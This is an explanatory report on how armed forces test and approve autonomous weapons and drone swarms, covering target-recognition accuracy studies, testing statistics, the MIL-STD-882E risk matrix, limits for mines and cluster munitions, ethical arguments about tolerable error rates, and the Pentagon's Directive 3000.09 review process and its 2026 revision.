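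In the broadest recent test, Liezenga and colleagues from TNO, Kongsberg, Rheinmetall, Hensoldt and several other European organisations compared eight families of widely used detectors on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles. They had recorded the frames at military and test sites in France and Norway and never made them public, so no detector could have trained on them. None had trained on the organisations' military pictures either. The best detector scored 29.3% when a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. No detector reached 10% on a stricter version of the score for objects seen from the air and smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels.

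These scores, which are not hit rates, may understate how useful the detectors would be. In some pictures the software found the tank but left the gun barrel out of its box, which lowered the score but would matter little to a soldier. All the aerial pictures came from France and all the ground pictures from Norway, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of viewpoint and place. Still, early in its approach an attack drone has to deal with small objects seen from the air. The researchers conclude that training on military pictures remains crucial, but such pictures are scarce.

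Results from actual drones are mostly anecdotal. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. He thinks it works better in a large offensive, when vehicles are in the open. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones she investigated. The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the Pentagon had trouble fitting it onto many different drones, and suppliers delivered it late.

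Classified systems trained on more images may do better than these, and an army with good results has reasons to keep them secret. But companies like to announce successes, and nobody has published a large trial showing that a drone's recogniser keeps a low error rate across seasons, terrains and camouflage. The public evidence suggests that recognisers can work well in conditions close to those they were trained on, often lose much of their accuracy in others, and recover some of it after retraining.

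### Simulation, staged trials and monitoring

Simulation is the obvious way to get thousands of trials. A computer generates the terrain, weather and sensor readings, and the drone's real software reacts to them as it would in flight. A few computers can run 2,995 missions overnight. But this gives the failure rate in the simulator, which may be far lower than the real one if the simulated tanks are a little too clean or the simulated radio links a little too good. Running more simulations narrows the statistical margin of error but doesn't correct this bias.

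The TNO experiment gives some idea of how much poor realism matters, although it concerned training, not testing. The image-editing model produced convincing leaves and nets but unconvincing versions of the special surface camouflage. On real vehicles with that camouflage, the detector's score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, a drop small enough that it might be due to chance. After the researchers tuned the editing model on 14 pairs of pictures, the score rose to 76.5. Testers can similarly check a simulator against reality by flying some of the simulated missions with real drones. If the real drones fail about as often and in the same places, the simulated results become more credible.

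Simulators are also useful for finding failures. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* describes programs that automatically search for conditions in which a model leaves its safe limits. Engineers have used them on problems such as a car's braking distance, and the paper suggests using them for drone navigation and target identification. It acknowledges that jamming, spoofing and the loss of sensors still need validation. Such a search shows how a drone fails, but it can't produce a failure rate because the program deliberately picks hard cases, so its tests aren't representative. An army also needs to test the drone on random missions to estimate how often it fails.

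Staged trials use real drones on a range. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, distinguishes three kinds. Developmental tests give engineers feedback on the design, operational tests try the weapon in realistic conditions before full production, and live-fire tests examine how well it survives and how much damage it does. The Pentagon has traditionally completed the first round of operational testing with weapons from a small early batch. Having so few weapons makes a long series of trials difficult, especially if the weapons destroy themselves in use. At $500 each, 2,995 one-way drones would cost about $1.5 million, which is affordable, but at $100,000 each they would cost about $300 million.

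Testers can save most of this money by putting the sensor and software on a reusable aircraft and recording what the drone would have attacked. This produces many decisions to study, but it leaves out the final dive, when the view changes fastest. It also leaves out the enemy, unless another team plays that role and is really free to break the test's rules.

GAO also recommended that the Pentagon test in repeated short rounds and make more use of digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a particular system. That would suit software that changes often. As of March 2026, GAO listed all 13 of its recommendations as open, and the Pentagon expected to finish most of the policy changes by the end of 2026 or 2027.

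No trial will cover everything, so an army also has to monitor its drones after it fields them. One method is to compare the images a drone collects in use with the training images and raise an alarm when they differ too much. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines three tools for this, using a search-and-rescue drone as an illustration, and measures both their speed and how well they detect a change. Speed matters because an alarm that comes after a strike is too late to prevent it and can only help with later ones. An alarm also shows only that the images look unusual, not that the recogniser is failing, and the recogniser may fail on ordinary-looking images without setting off an alarm.

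Because one-way drones may leave no recording, an army will probably learn more about the strikes it can film than about those deep behind enemy lines. If the filmed strikes are the easier ones, the measured error rate will be too low.

### Why swarms need so many more tests

Testing is harder for a swarm because its drones react to one another. Suppose each of ten drones can be in one of four states: working normally, cut off from the radio link, lost, or working with a wrong label for something it has seen. The swarm then has 4^10, or about a million, possible combinations. Counting only how many drones are in each state reduces this to 286, but which drones they are usually matters too. A drone that loses its link in the middle of the group may cut off others, while one at the edge may not.

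The number of possible links in a swarm grows faster than the number of drones. Ten drones have 45 pairs that might exchange data, and 100 drones have 4,950. If each of the 45 links can be up or down, there are about 35 trillion patterns, not counting the order in which messages arrive. A fault such as two drones claiming the same truck may appear only when one message is late by a second or two. A successful trial with ten drones therefore gives limited assurance about a swarm of 100.

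Testers don't have to try every pattern of lost links and false sightings. The formula for trials without a failure doesn't include the number of possible situations, so 2,995 missions chosen at random from those the swarm will really face are enough for the same claim. But each trial is now a mission by the whole swarm, so testing a swarm of 100 drones would take almost 300,000 flights. To choose missions at random, the testers also need to know how often each pattern will occur in a war, which they can mostly only guess.

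The way people control the swarm can add to the situations that need testing. Bateman and Manson describe a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms that obey spoken commands, and Manson thinks a very large number of things could go wrong. Testers can work through every button on a 20-button control panel, but they can't list every spoken order, because two officers may word the same order differently, and one of them may be shouting over gunfire.

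## How much error is tolerable

Even a perfect test can't show whether one wrong attack in 1,000 missions is tolerable, because that depends on how much harm the errors do, who suffers it and what the drone achieves. Anyone who sets a reliability threshold, the error rate above which an army may not field or use a weapon, is choosing how much risk to impose on other people. An army could fix a maximum error rate in advance, require the weapon to do no worse than a person, or weigh the expected harm against the military gain.

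### The American safety standard

American weapons engineers rate risks with the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). They assign each hazard a severity and a probability, which together determine its risk level. A hazard is "Catastrophic" if it could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. "Critical" hazards could partly disable someone for life or put three people in hospital, "Marginal" ones could make someone miss a day's work, and "Negligible" ones do less.

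| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

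The table does not forbid any level of risk, because the standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a service's top acquisition official accepts High risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts Serious ones, and the programme's manager accepts the rest. A representative of the weapon's users must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but nobody in the procedure represents the civilians the weapon might hit.

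The numbers are less scientific than they look. According to a presentation hosted by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, a committee chose them, and one in a million came from the munitions field, where it "seemed 'unapproachable'". The levels also skip from one in 1,000 to one in a million because there were too few of them for each to be a tenth of the one before.

The table has two further weaknesses when applied to drones. First, the probability can refer to the life of a single item. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong object once in 2,000 missions. A one-way drone flies only one mission, so the error is Remote and the risk Serious. A reusable drone that flies 500 missions has about a 22% chance of at least one such error in its life, so the error is Frequent and the risk High. Yet an army that launches 10,000 of the one-way drones should expect five wrong attacks. The standard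 also describes probabilities for a whole fleet, but only in words. Second, a wrong strike that kills one person and a swarm error that kills a hundred are both rated Catastrophic.

Software gets separate treatment. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, quotes the standard's warning that engineers can't estimate the reliability of software as they do for hardware. They instead put each software function into one of five control categories:

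1. Autonomous software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can catch its errors in time.
2. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in, or requires an operator to act immediately.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software has several independent safeguards behind it.
4. Influential software gives an operator safety-related information, but he doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
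5. The last category has no effect on safety.

These terms don't match the ones in Directive 3000.09. An operator-supervised gun is autonomous under the directive but could be semi-autonomous here if there is time to stop it.

The control category and the severity determine how thoroughly engineers must check the software. For autonomous software that could kill someone, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests, or record the risk as High. These rules set how much checking is required but don't limit how often the software can err. A team could do all of it for an image recogniser and still not know how often the recogniser mistakes buses for tanks, since reading the code reveals little about what a trained model has learned. In 2024 the US Army's aviation and missile safety office was still working out how to adapt risk assessment to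 AI (Mutuel, 2024, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*).

The Pentagon added civilian harm to the standard in September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the Pentagon's plan for protecting civilians had called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch. The revised standard defines civilian harm and lists mitigating it among the requirements engineers may have to meet. None of the changes Hales describes sets a limit on how likely the harm may be.

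### Limits for mines and submunitions

Some weapons rules contain binding figures. Under the CCW's amended mine protocol of 1996, reprinted in GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, at most 10% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that at most one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 mines may leave up to 1,000 that haven't self-destructed after a month, but only ten that still work after four months. The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. States could delay compliance by up to nine years for mines they already had.

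In 2008 US Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, must leave less than 1% of those bomblets unexploded if used after 2018. Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* describes this as an "unwaiverable requirement". The Pentagon dropped it in November 2017, 13 months before it was due to take effect. According to Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017), the new policy lets commanders use less reliable munitions in extreme situations and sets no deadline for replacing them. It also accepts munitions that miss the 1% limit but can disarm or destroy themselves within 15 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know About the US Military’s New Cluster*. In July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine cluster shells with a failure rate that the Pentagon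 put at no more than 2.35%, over twice the abandoned limit.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States has not joined, bans cluster munitions regardless of their failure rate. Its definition excludes munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. This exempts some artillery shells whose submunitions search for vehicles as they fall. The treaty sets no limit on how often these submunitions may engage the wrong target.

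The percentages also leave out attacks on the wrong target, because they count only weapons that fail to explode or to switch themselves off. A mine that meets both limits can kill a farmer on its third day while working as designed. These failure rates are easier to regulate because testers can lay mines in a field and count the ones that fail to switch off, whereas the share of attacks that hit the wrong vehicle changes with the traffic on the road.

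No armed force appears to have published a numerical limit for attacks on the wrong target. The nearest thing is a 2024 report in the Israeli magazine +972, which cited unnamed intelligence officers. They said the Israeli army had approved the use of Lavender, a program that listed suspected militants, after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database. Armies have reasons not to publish a figure, since the enemy would learn something about the weapon from it and they would be announcing how many mistaken attacks they were prepared to make.

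A fixed number would still have advantages. An army can put it in a contract, testers can check it, and a commander can't quietly relax it during a battle. But someone has to decide what to count. Patriot would have failed a 1% limit in 2003 if the limit applied to engagements, but met it if the limit applied to coalition sorties. A government can also abandon a limit when it becomes inconvenient, as the United States did with its limit for submunitions, although it at least had to do so openly.

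### No worse than a person

Many people find it more natural to compare the weapon with the people it would replace. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that states are obliged to deploy autonomous weapons that obey the law of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop, such as a piloted drone. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, refusing to use it means accepting additional deaths.

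The right human benchmark is not obvious. The average includes exhausted soldiers and a few who kill civilians on purpose, so matching it may not be much of an achievement. The best crews set a higher standard, and a person using the same recognition software might do better than either alone. Performance also depends on conditions. An analyst with ten minutes of video should identify targets more accurately than a drone with ten seconds, but the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data under pressure. A fair comparison would use whoever would otherwise do the job, with the time and equipment they would really have.

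The result can also depend on whether one compares error rates or the number of mistakes. Suppose pilots make 100 attacks in a month and three hit the wrong object, while autonomous drones make 1,000 attacks and 20 hit the wrong object. The drones have the lower error rate, 2% against 3%, but they make nearly seven times as many mistakes. They also destroy about ten times as many targets. Whether civilians are better off depends on whether the army would have attacked those extra targets by other means.

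Even with agreement on all this, the comparison takes a great deal of data. Statisticians often want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (the 5% level). If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of engagements needed on each side is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling an error rate of 2% from one of 3% takes about 3,800 engagements by drones and another 3,800 by people. Telling 0.2% from 0.3% takes about 39,000 of each. Larger differences are easier to detect, so telling 1% from 3% takes about 770 of each. By comparison, Patriot crews fired at only 11 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

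A small trial can hide the fact that a drone makes more mistakes than people do. If each handled 300 engagements, people who err 2% of the time would make about six mistakes, and a drone that errs 3% of the time would make about nine. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a manufacturer might announce that the drone was "not significantly worse". To show that it is no worse, testers have to decide beforehand how much worse would still be acceptable, then collect enough data to rule out a larger difference. An army that compares drones with people therefore still has to choose how much error to tolerate.

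Testers could show people and software the same recordings and compare their answers. But nobody in a laboratory is tired or under fire, so the people would probably make fewer errors than they would in combat. Wartime records may also understate human error, because armies don't investigate every strike and soldiers may not know whom they hit. The APA article's standard is reasonable in principle, but at present hardly anyone could show that a particular weapon meets it.

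### Who bears the risk and who benefits

Proportionality already requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and an army could set error limits the same way. It might accept a 5% chance of hitting the wrong object to save a ship with 300 people on board, but not to destroy one truck. This is more flexible than a fixed limit, but the officer who wants to attack usually estimates both the harm and the gain. The two have no common unit, and an army that fears defeat can justify almost any error rate.

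Adding up lives also ignores who is in danger. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) defends some autonomous weapons without such a sum. It starts from the "tolerance level" of engineered systems, meaning how reliable a system ought to be. For a bridge, this level depends on the cost of building it, its value, the expected harm from a collapse and who would suffer that harm. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

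A serious objection is that the risks of war differ from the risks of using a bridge. People who cross a bridge accept a small risk and benefit from the crossing. If country B sends robots in place of soldiers, its soldiers become safer, but civilians in country A face a danger they never agreed to. On this view, the tolerance for error must be so strict that someone is to blame for every civilian the robots kill.

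Simpson and Müller borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why the distribution of risk matters. Twenty million people each face a 1-in-500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 die. A second nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, yet it seems wrong because it puts some people at greater risk for the sake of others.

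Simpson and Müller answer that autonomous weapons needn't resemble the second policy. Country A's civilians are already in a war, so the risk they face from robots should be compared with the risk they would face from an all-human army. If the robots lower that risk, the civilians gain too, although B's soldiers gain more. Simpson and Müller compare this to a dam above a village that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if that is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

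They derive two conditions from this. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. Military gain can't justify an exception to the first condition, so their test is stricter than simply weighing harm against gain. They mention robots that attack one civilian for every 100 fighters only to illustrate a tolerance level that isn't strict, and they don't recommend it as a limit.

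The argument is persuasive if robots replace soldiers in the same battles, but weaker if cheap drones lead an army to attack places it would otherwise have left alone, because civilians there would have faced little risk without the attacks. In the earlier example, the drones with the 2% error rate would fail the first condition unless the army would have made most of the extra attacks anyway. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that such weapons may make going to war too easy, but do not resolve it.

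Their argument also treats country A's civilians as a single group. Suppose drones halve the risk for most people in a district but quadruple it for farmers, because the recogniser misclassifies tractors as armoured vehicles. Fewer people might die overall, but the farmers would be in the position of Lenman's unlucky million. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the weapon should have to lower the risk for each recognisable group, not just the average risk.

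The second condition is hard to apply because software keeps improving. An army can nearly always reduce errors by testing for another year, so somebody has to decide when to stop, especially if military leaders see delay as a risk too. Simpson and Müller want public authorities to set the tolerance level and license weapons only after thorough testing. Some people object that being killed by a machine is uniquely horrible or disrespectful, and Simpson and Müller predict that this feeling will fade as robots become familiar. It may, but that wouldn't show that the objection was mistaken.

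### Three weapons compared

*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that autonomous weapons differ too much in design and setting for anyone to judge them all at once. For the same reason, no single error limit suits all of them.

For a ship's anti-missile gun, a fixed limit on errors makes more sense per hour in automatic mode than per shot, because the gun rarely fires. The gun is hard to compare with a person, since nobody can aim by hand at a missile seconds away, but people still decide when it may fire. In a 1996 exercise, an officer on a Japanese destroyer gave the order to fire too early, and the ship's gun shot down the American aircraft towing its target. Both airmen survived. The gun can save a whole crew, and its range of a few kilometres is too short to reach airliners at cruising height. It may even protect airliners, if having a last line of defence lets a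 captain wait longer before firing at an unidentified aircraft. All three approaches could permit such a gun if the crew uses automatic mode only when an attack is likely.

An anti-tank drone on an empty front could also pass, though less securely. If 950 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the recogniser that flags 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones would flag about 903 military vehicles and one civilian vehicle, an error rate of about 0.1%. That would satisfy a limit of one in 100 and narrowly miss one in 1,000. The drone might well endanger fewer civilians than an artillery barrage, and destroying tanks is a substantial gain. But the calculation counts armoured ambulances, which the law protects, as correct targets, and they are among the vehicles most likely to be at a front. The figures also stop applying if refugees start using the road.

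Suppose an anti-personnel drone in a town sees 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters. If it flags 95% of the fighters and only one civilian in 1,000, it picks out 95 fighters and about ten civilians. To keep civilians below 1% of those it attacks, it could flag only about one civilian in 10,000, and testers would need some 30,000 correct decisions in a row to support that claim. They would also need to know who really was a fighter. Soldiers also make terrible mistakes in towns, so the drone might conceivably do no worse, but nobody has a reliable count of those mistakes for comparison. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose objections Simpson and Müller set out to answer, concludes in *Robots and respect* that using autonomous weapons against infantry in towns is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. Simpson and Müller's second condition arguably requires a person to confirm each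 target if that would reduce the risk to civilians, and the drone would then be semi-autonomous.

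## How armed forces approve an autonomous weapon

After an army measures how often a weapon makes errors, someone must still decide whether that rate is low enough. The fullest public account of who decides, and when, is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops them and again before troops receive them, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon.

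Suppose the US Army wants a swarm of 40 one-way drones to hunt vehicles. An officer draws a box on a map, sets a 20-minute limit, selects tanks and rocket launchers as targets, and launches the swarm. The drones share sightings and use them to assign each drone a vehicle to attack.

### Whether the swarm needs senior approval

The directive would cover the swarm because it applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of armed systems with autonomous functions. Besides mines, it excludes cyber tools, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed vehicles. The last exclusion could matter if some of the 40 drones carried only cameras. A scout drone reviewed by itself would fall outside the directive, even though its sightings determine what the armed drones attack. Reviewing the swarm as a single weapon avoids this problem.

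Early research doesn't need senior approval either. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon's emerging-capabilities policy office when the 2023 version of the directive came out, told reporters that it does not cover the science and technology phase. The Army could build prototypes and fly them in field experiments before seeking approval. But it could not use them in a war without approval, because the directive counts any operational use as fielding, even of a prototype.

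The US Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review.

| Exempt weapons | Would the swarm qualify? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use | Only if an officer chose every vehicle or specific group, and the Army never intended anything else |
| Supervised weapons that strike equipment to defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks | No, because it searches for targets that aren't attacking |
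| Supervised weapons that strike equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations | Perhaps, if the Army presented it as an escort for robotic trucks |
| Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers | No, because it carries explosives |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, which the Pentagon added in 2023, is the easiest to interpret broadly. Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend the drone. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but that includes tanks with people inside. On a strict reading, it wouldn't cover a swarm that searches an area several kilometres away, because the swarm isn't defending anything.

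The directive calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt from senior approval, before development and again before fielding. A Pentagon-wide working group can advise on whether a weapon needs that approval, but only if asked. An Army office in a hurry may therefore decide for itself whether its weapon has to go through the slower process.

The 2023 version also widened the exemption for defending bases and crewed platforms. The supervised weapon no longer has to be in the same place as the base it protects, as long as a network connects them. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could keep firing after the network failed, with no supervisor on site. The text doesn't clearly settle this, because it limits the exemption to weapons designed to let operators intervene, and a weapon with a broken link still has that design.

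### Approval before development

The imagined swarm doesn't qualify for an exemption, so the Army sends a request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. Before formal development begins, that under secretary must approve it, as must the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. In the Pentagon's largest programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when a project moves from maturing its technology to full engineering. In others, it begins after a preliminary design review. On a fast-track programme that skips many of the usual steps, it may be hard to tell exactly when formal development begins.

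At this stage the officials mostly check designs and plans, because there is little to test. The design must let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and it must keep attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the swarm can't stay within those limits, it has to end the attack or ask an operator before continuing. A drone chasing a rocket launcher would have to turn back at the edge of the box, and so would one still searching after 20 minutes. These limits have to work without a radio link, so they must be in each drone's own software. Even then, spoofed satellite navigation could lead the drones out of the box.

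The officials also check that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to "non-targets", which would include ambulances and buses. They examine protections against tampering and hacking, plans for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review. The more harm an unintended engagement could do, the stricter the planned testing has to be.

None of these checks includes a numerical threshold. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it doesn't set any, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any since. The directive also uses the standard of "sufficient confidence", which three officials could reasonably consider met after 300 test missions without a wrong attack, while their successors could require 3,000.

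### Testing and approval before fielding

The Army then has to verify that the swarm meets its specification and validate that it does the job its users need. The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is especially relevant to a swarm, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data to correct faults that appear in the field.

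These duties apply however the Army buys the swarm, but independent scrutiny may not. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work before troops get them. It approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes and of others on its oversight list, and a swarm of cheap drones might be in neither group. In that case the Army would still have to test the swarm, but it would largely be evaluating its own work.

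The Army may not field the swarm until the policy under secretary and the vice chairman approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in place of the research under secretary. They now look for results instead of plans: tests under realistic conditions, trained crews, an interface that operators understand, and a completed legal review. They also require a way to monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, its data or how troops use it. This is one of the harder conditions to meet for one-way drones, which may leave no recording.

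### Waivers and later changes

In a case of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the two decisions can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define that phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the Army would still have to test the swarm and have lawyers examine it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver.

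The directive's rules on changes are strict, at least on paper. After the first round of operational testing, engineers have to show that a software change has not weakened critical safety features. If the test director asks for it, each new or revised "operating state", which the glossary defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status, also gets its own tests. A swarm has far too many combinations of these states to test one by one, so testers can follow the rule only if they group the combinations and sample from them.

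A weapon needs both approvals from the senior officials again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. Moving the swarm from a desert to a green, hilly country would probably count, because recognition software has performed badly after such moves, but retraining it on 200 more pictures of the same tanks probably wouldn't. Whether changes between these extremes count as "substantially" different is open to argument. If every weekly update needed two new approvals, the Army would stop updating its drones or stop asking for approval. The officials could avoid that by approving a range of changes in advance, provided each new version passes a fixed set of tests.

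### The lawyers' review

The legal review is older than the directive and covers far more weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974. Directive 3000.09 requires one for every purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including weapons exempt from the senior review.

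The lawyers first ask whether a treaty or other specific rule bans the weapon. They then ask whether by nature it causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate. They judge the weapon by its expected use. A swarm that is lawful against an armoured column on an empty plain might be unlawful in a town, so a careful reviewer would approve it only for certain settings. The commander has to judge proportionality later, for each attack.

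Lawyers reviewing a rifle can learn most of what they need from its design, but for a drone swarm they depend on test results, because a swarm whose target-recognition software fails too often could be indiscriminate in practice. They also need to know how much civilian traffic the testers assumed, because software that mistakes few civilian vehicles for targets at the front may mistake many on a busy road.

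Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them. Only a minority of the protocol's parties are known to have a regular review procedure. A legal review therefore gives the public little assurance, though it can still stop a bad weapon if the ministry's lawyers have real authority.

### How often the Pentagon has used the senior review

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or the Pentagon had waived it for those that did. It also noted that the most advanced autonomous programmes were still experimental, which would have delayed the question of whether they needed a review.

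Since then the Pentagon has been less open. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly refused to discuss any particular weapon. One senior official did say, "We have started that process", but added that the details were classified. This suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review by August 2023, but it doesn't show how many had or whether any were approved. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of March 2026 senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

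Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. A count of zero could mean that the directive had restrained developers, who kept a person selecting each target to avoid the review, or that they had interpreted the exemptions too broadly. Congress is better placed to find out, because the Pentagon has to send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029.

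### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), usually called Memorandum 11, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. CSIS points out that the yearly reviews to follow put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

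The administration mainly argues that caution has drawbacks too. The memorandum accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and kept the best tools from troops, while competitors built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. It also argues that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. It calls for rigorous testing and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable, as well as for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It doesn't order the Pentagon to drop the senior review or weaken any particular test, so its effect depends largely on which barriers officials consider unnecessary.

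Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He also raised a less familiar concern, that if an American weapon killed people in a country hosting American forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. An enemy who knew this could try to trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons in their territory.

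The argument is plausible, though one accident may not have such a large effect. Britain stayed in the coalition after an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado in 2003. But the Tornado's crew were fighting in a war their government had joined, and a government whose civilians died in peacetime would face much more pressure. Enemies already use decoys and false signals, so one might also use them for political effect.

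Gallego had asked for answers by 26 June and had not yet received any when he spoke to NOTUS, an American news site, the week after he sent the letter. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also quotes a Pentagon official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That doesn't fit the directive's text, which sets out how to approve weapons that select targets without an operator. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried than Gallego because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told the site that any AI policy could be out of date in six months. That is a reasonable argument for yearly reviews, but it doesn't show that the first one had to take only 90 days.

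The memorandum also ordered agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days. The directive was due a month earlier, although its testing rules would presumably draw on those methods.

By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not published a revised directive. It may have finished one without releasing it, but the law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2023 text remains the only public guide to the procedure. Meanwhile, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is pushing to have the command working by October 2027.

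Congress might make the procedure harder to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would write the existing review into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would address one of the main gaps in the evidence, because the public record now consists mostly of leaks and a few inquiries into deaths. However, the repository would help outsiders only if the Pentagon published some of it. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Negotiators were still working on a common text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

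### What government auditors found

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test director's office to cut its civilian workforce and drop any work that the law doesn't require. Between January and June 2026, GAO compared staffing records from before and after the order and interviewed officials. It concluded in its 30 June report that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The office lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Liang adds that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funds by two-thirds, but the Senate committee's draft would give it more to do.

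The largest gap is on the fast track, officially the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets the armed forces skip some of the usual steps to finish a prototype or field a weapon within five years. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track efforts. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. GAO's yearly survey of weapons programmes found that the Pentagon was using the fast track more than before.

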